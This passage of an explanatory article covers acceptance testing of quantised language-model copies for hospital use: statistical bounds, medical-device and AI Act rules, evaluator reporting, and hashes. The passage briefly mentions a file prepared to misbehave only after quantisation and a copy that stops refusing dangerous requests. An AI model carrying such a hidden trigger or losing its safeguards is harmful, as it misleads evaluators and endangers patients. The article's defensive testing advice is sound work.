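Copies that met the 5% limit overall could still exceed it for one type of decision. The original OpenBioLLM-70B accepted 17.4% of the findings that its NF4 copy rejected. Because the model rejects so few findings, these disagreements hardly affected the overall rate, and the 17.4% figure is imprecise. In a hospital, each such disagreement could remove a genuine finding from a patient's record without anyone noticing. Lazem and Teahan therefore recommend separate limits for acceptances and rejections.

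Their method measures agreement with the original model, which may itself be wrong. In a separate test against human labels, NF4 changed the models' F1 scores for finding disease names by 0.045 on average, and the largest fall was 0.132. No clinician judged how much the disagreements would matter to patients.

### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose a team gives a copy 300 urgent cases and it handles all of them correctly. If the copy fails on each case with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

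(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The copy could therefore still fail in about 1% of cases. After a test with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Twagirayezu and Mitra's HealthBench sample had only 19 emergency conversations, so even a perfect result on those would have left a failure rate of 15% possible.

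The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the model will later be used on. If all 300 cases are in English and a fifth of the patients write in Arabic, the limit doesn't apply to that fifth.

Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose the original gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the copy 99.5%, and a task takes 200 steps, all of which have to be right:

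- Original: 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82
- Copy: 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A difference of 0.4 percentage points in the success rate per step is enough to turn a model that usually completes the task into one that usually fails. A test of single steps could easily miss this difference, because the copy would get through 300 steps without a mistake 22% of the time. Even if the copy made no mistakes in 300 steps, its success rate on the whole task could still be only 14%.

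In a real task, a model may correct an earlier mistake or build on it, so its steps are not independent. Measuring how mistakes affect the outcome therefore requires testing complete tasks at their real length.

### Medical-device rules for changed software

In the United States, software intended to diagnose disease or guide treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new clearance. For smaller changes, the manufacturer still has to check the new version and record why it did not seek clearance. The EU's medical-device regulation similarly requires approval for changes to a certified device that could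 affect its safety or performance.

The FDA's rule on changes does not mention quantisation, but re-quantising the model inside a device changes the device's software. Whether the change needs a new clearance depends on how it could affect the results. A fall in triage accuracy from 68.9% to 43.1% would be significant. A manufacturer that expects no such fall needs test results to support that view.

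The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a change control plan in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests for each and the acceptable results. A manufacturer that expects to move its model to a new 4-bit format could include that change in the plan, and would not need a new clearance if the 4-bit copy passed the tests.

These rules depend on what the manufacturer intends the product for. A volunteer who uploads a 4-bit copy of a general chat model is not selling a medical device, even if a doctor downloads it. In that case, the hospital itself has to check the copy.

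### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, but only if the change is large enough. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

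According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, fixed thresholds apply if the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute. The lower threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. Neither the main test nor the rule of thumb mentions number formats.

Quantisation uses far less compute than these amounts, even when it includes further training. NVIDIA's distillation of its Llama Nemotron model took very roughly 10²⁰ operations, well under 1% of the lower threshold. So by the rule of thumb, people who quantise models will almost never become providers.

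The main test leaves more room for argument. If a copy of a highly capable model stopped refusing dangerous requests, one could say that its systemic risk had changed significantly, even though the conversion took only minutes. Even then, the person who made the copy would count as the provider only in relation to the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

The Commission's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, includes a documentation form where they record the names of a model's public versions and, where available, evidence of authenticity such as a file hash. DeepSeek (2026) uses very similar headings in its documentation for V4. The document lists the two models, their sizes and their licence, and refers readers to Hugging Face for the required hardware and software. It gives no number format, hash or test results,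 so a hospital could not use it to work out which file DeepSeek had tested.

### Which weights government evaluators tested

Government evaluators have no product to sell, so their results could be a useful independent check on an open model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on rented H200 and B200 chips using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to rule out configuration errors. CAISI does not state the number format, the revision of the weights, a file hash, or which tests ran on which type of chip.

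Reproducing a known score is a sensible check, but science questions would not reveal faults in tool calls like those Moonshot found at several hosts. Such faults matter here because CAISI's cybersecurity and software tests depend on tools.

DeepSeek has since replaced the weights. NVIDIA's page for the new version, V4-Pro-0813, lists scores of 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 72.1% for the preview, and 83.3% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 52.7%. CAISI's conclusion that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models applies to the preview. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the preview, in July 2026, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it. Someone who downloads "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" today and relies on either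 result could seriously underestimate what the model can do.

CAISI gave less detail about Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. It did not name the weights, number format or host, and referred readers to an earlier report on DeepSeek for its methods. K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test, about 15 points lower than in Moonshot's. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits. That may well explain the gap, but readers can't rule out a problem with how CAISI ran the model.

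CAISI lists a GPQA score of 71.2% for "gpt-oss" without giving the model's size or reasoning level. That is close to OpenAI's score for the smaller model at the high reasoning setting, so CAISI may have tested that model, or the larger one with less reasoning.

### Hashes, signatures and pinned versions

A modern hash, or checksum, such as SHA-256 is a code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the file it tested, users can hash their own download and check whether it is the same file.

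A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and that the file has not changed since. This protects users from tampered copies, but a company can sign a file it has never tested.

Pinning a version means telling the software to fetch one exact revision of a repository instead of the latest. This would have protected a user when Unsloth changed the files in its builds but kept the same labels. The user also has to keep a copy, in case the publisher deletes the old revision.

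None of these checks shows how a model behaves. A hash of the weights does not cover the chat template, the sampling settings or the serving software, and gpt-oss's template changed while its weights stayed the same. Two files with different hashes can contain the same model, for example if the weights are split into a different number of parts. A quantised copy always has a different hash from the original, however good or bad the copy is.

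Even a valid signature on the original is no guarantee for a copy, because someone can prepare a file to misbehave only after quantisation.

### An acceptance test for a quantised copy

Suppose a hospital wants to use a 4-bit copy to flag urgent messages from patients, and has already found the original good enough for the job. It could test the copy as follows:

1. **Fix the artefact.** Record the hashes of the weights and the chat template, the version of the serving software, the type of chip and the sampling settings. A change to any of these means at least a partial retest.
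2. **Set the tolerated differences.** Clinicians decide these before anyone sees a result, with a separate limit for each kind of error. They might accept that the copy misses up to 1% of the urgent messages that the original flags, but allow 5% more false alarms.
3. **Run both models on the same cases.** The cases should come from the hospital's own work, in all the languages its patients use. If the model will carry out long tasks, the test needs complete ones.
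4. **Test safety in the same way.** Give both models harmful requests, and also harmless requests that sound harmful, because a copy can get worse by refusing too much.
5. **Include a control.** Run the original twice to see how much its own answers vary. An 8-bit copy made with the same software is a useful second control.
6. **Compare the upper confidence limit with the tolerated difference.** With 300 urgent messages and no misses, the limit is just under 1%, and the copy passes. A single miss raises it to about 1.6%, and the copy fails. With 500 urgent messages, the copy could miss one and still pass.

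NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. In this example, the hospital assumes that the messages are independent and typical of those it will receive. If 50 of the 300 came from one patient, the test would provide much weaker evidence than 300 independent messages would.

A copy that fails may still be useful for part of the work. Lazem and Teahan used the gap between a copy's scores for "accept" and "reject" as a measure of its confidence. On half of the cases, they found the smallest gap at which the upper limit on disagreement was within 5%. The copy then handled the cases above that gap and passed the others to the original. With separate limits for acceptances and rejections, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-72B passed 1.1% of its decisions to the original, and the worst copy passed 20.2%.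 The hospital still has to keep the original available somewhere, which reduces the saving.

### When less testing is enough

Full retesting is expensive, and a new copy, chip or software version may appear every few weeks. Clinicians' time usually costs more than computing time, except for long tasks like the ones Migdał ran. A paired test takes less of the clinicians' time because they read only the cases where the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 3% of 2,500 decisions, the clinicians have 75 cases to judge.

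Delaying the use of a 4-bit copy until it is proven to match the original perfectly can also do harm. If the hospital has only one chip, the alternative may be a much smaller model, or an outside service that receives the patients' data. A copy that scores a point or two lower than the original could easily be better than either.

Many uses do not need a formal test. How much testing makes sense depends mainly on whether a person would notice a mistake in time to correct it. Someone who asks a model to draft an email reads the draft before sending it and can fix any mistakes, so the existing evidence on 4-bit builds and an afternoon of trying the copy out are enough. A hospital could let its staff draft newsletters with a 4-bit copy it has not formally tested, but it should run the full test before using that copy to decide which patients get a call back today.
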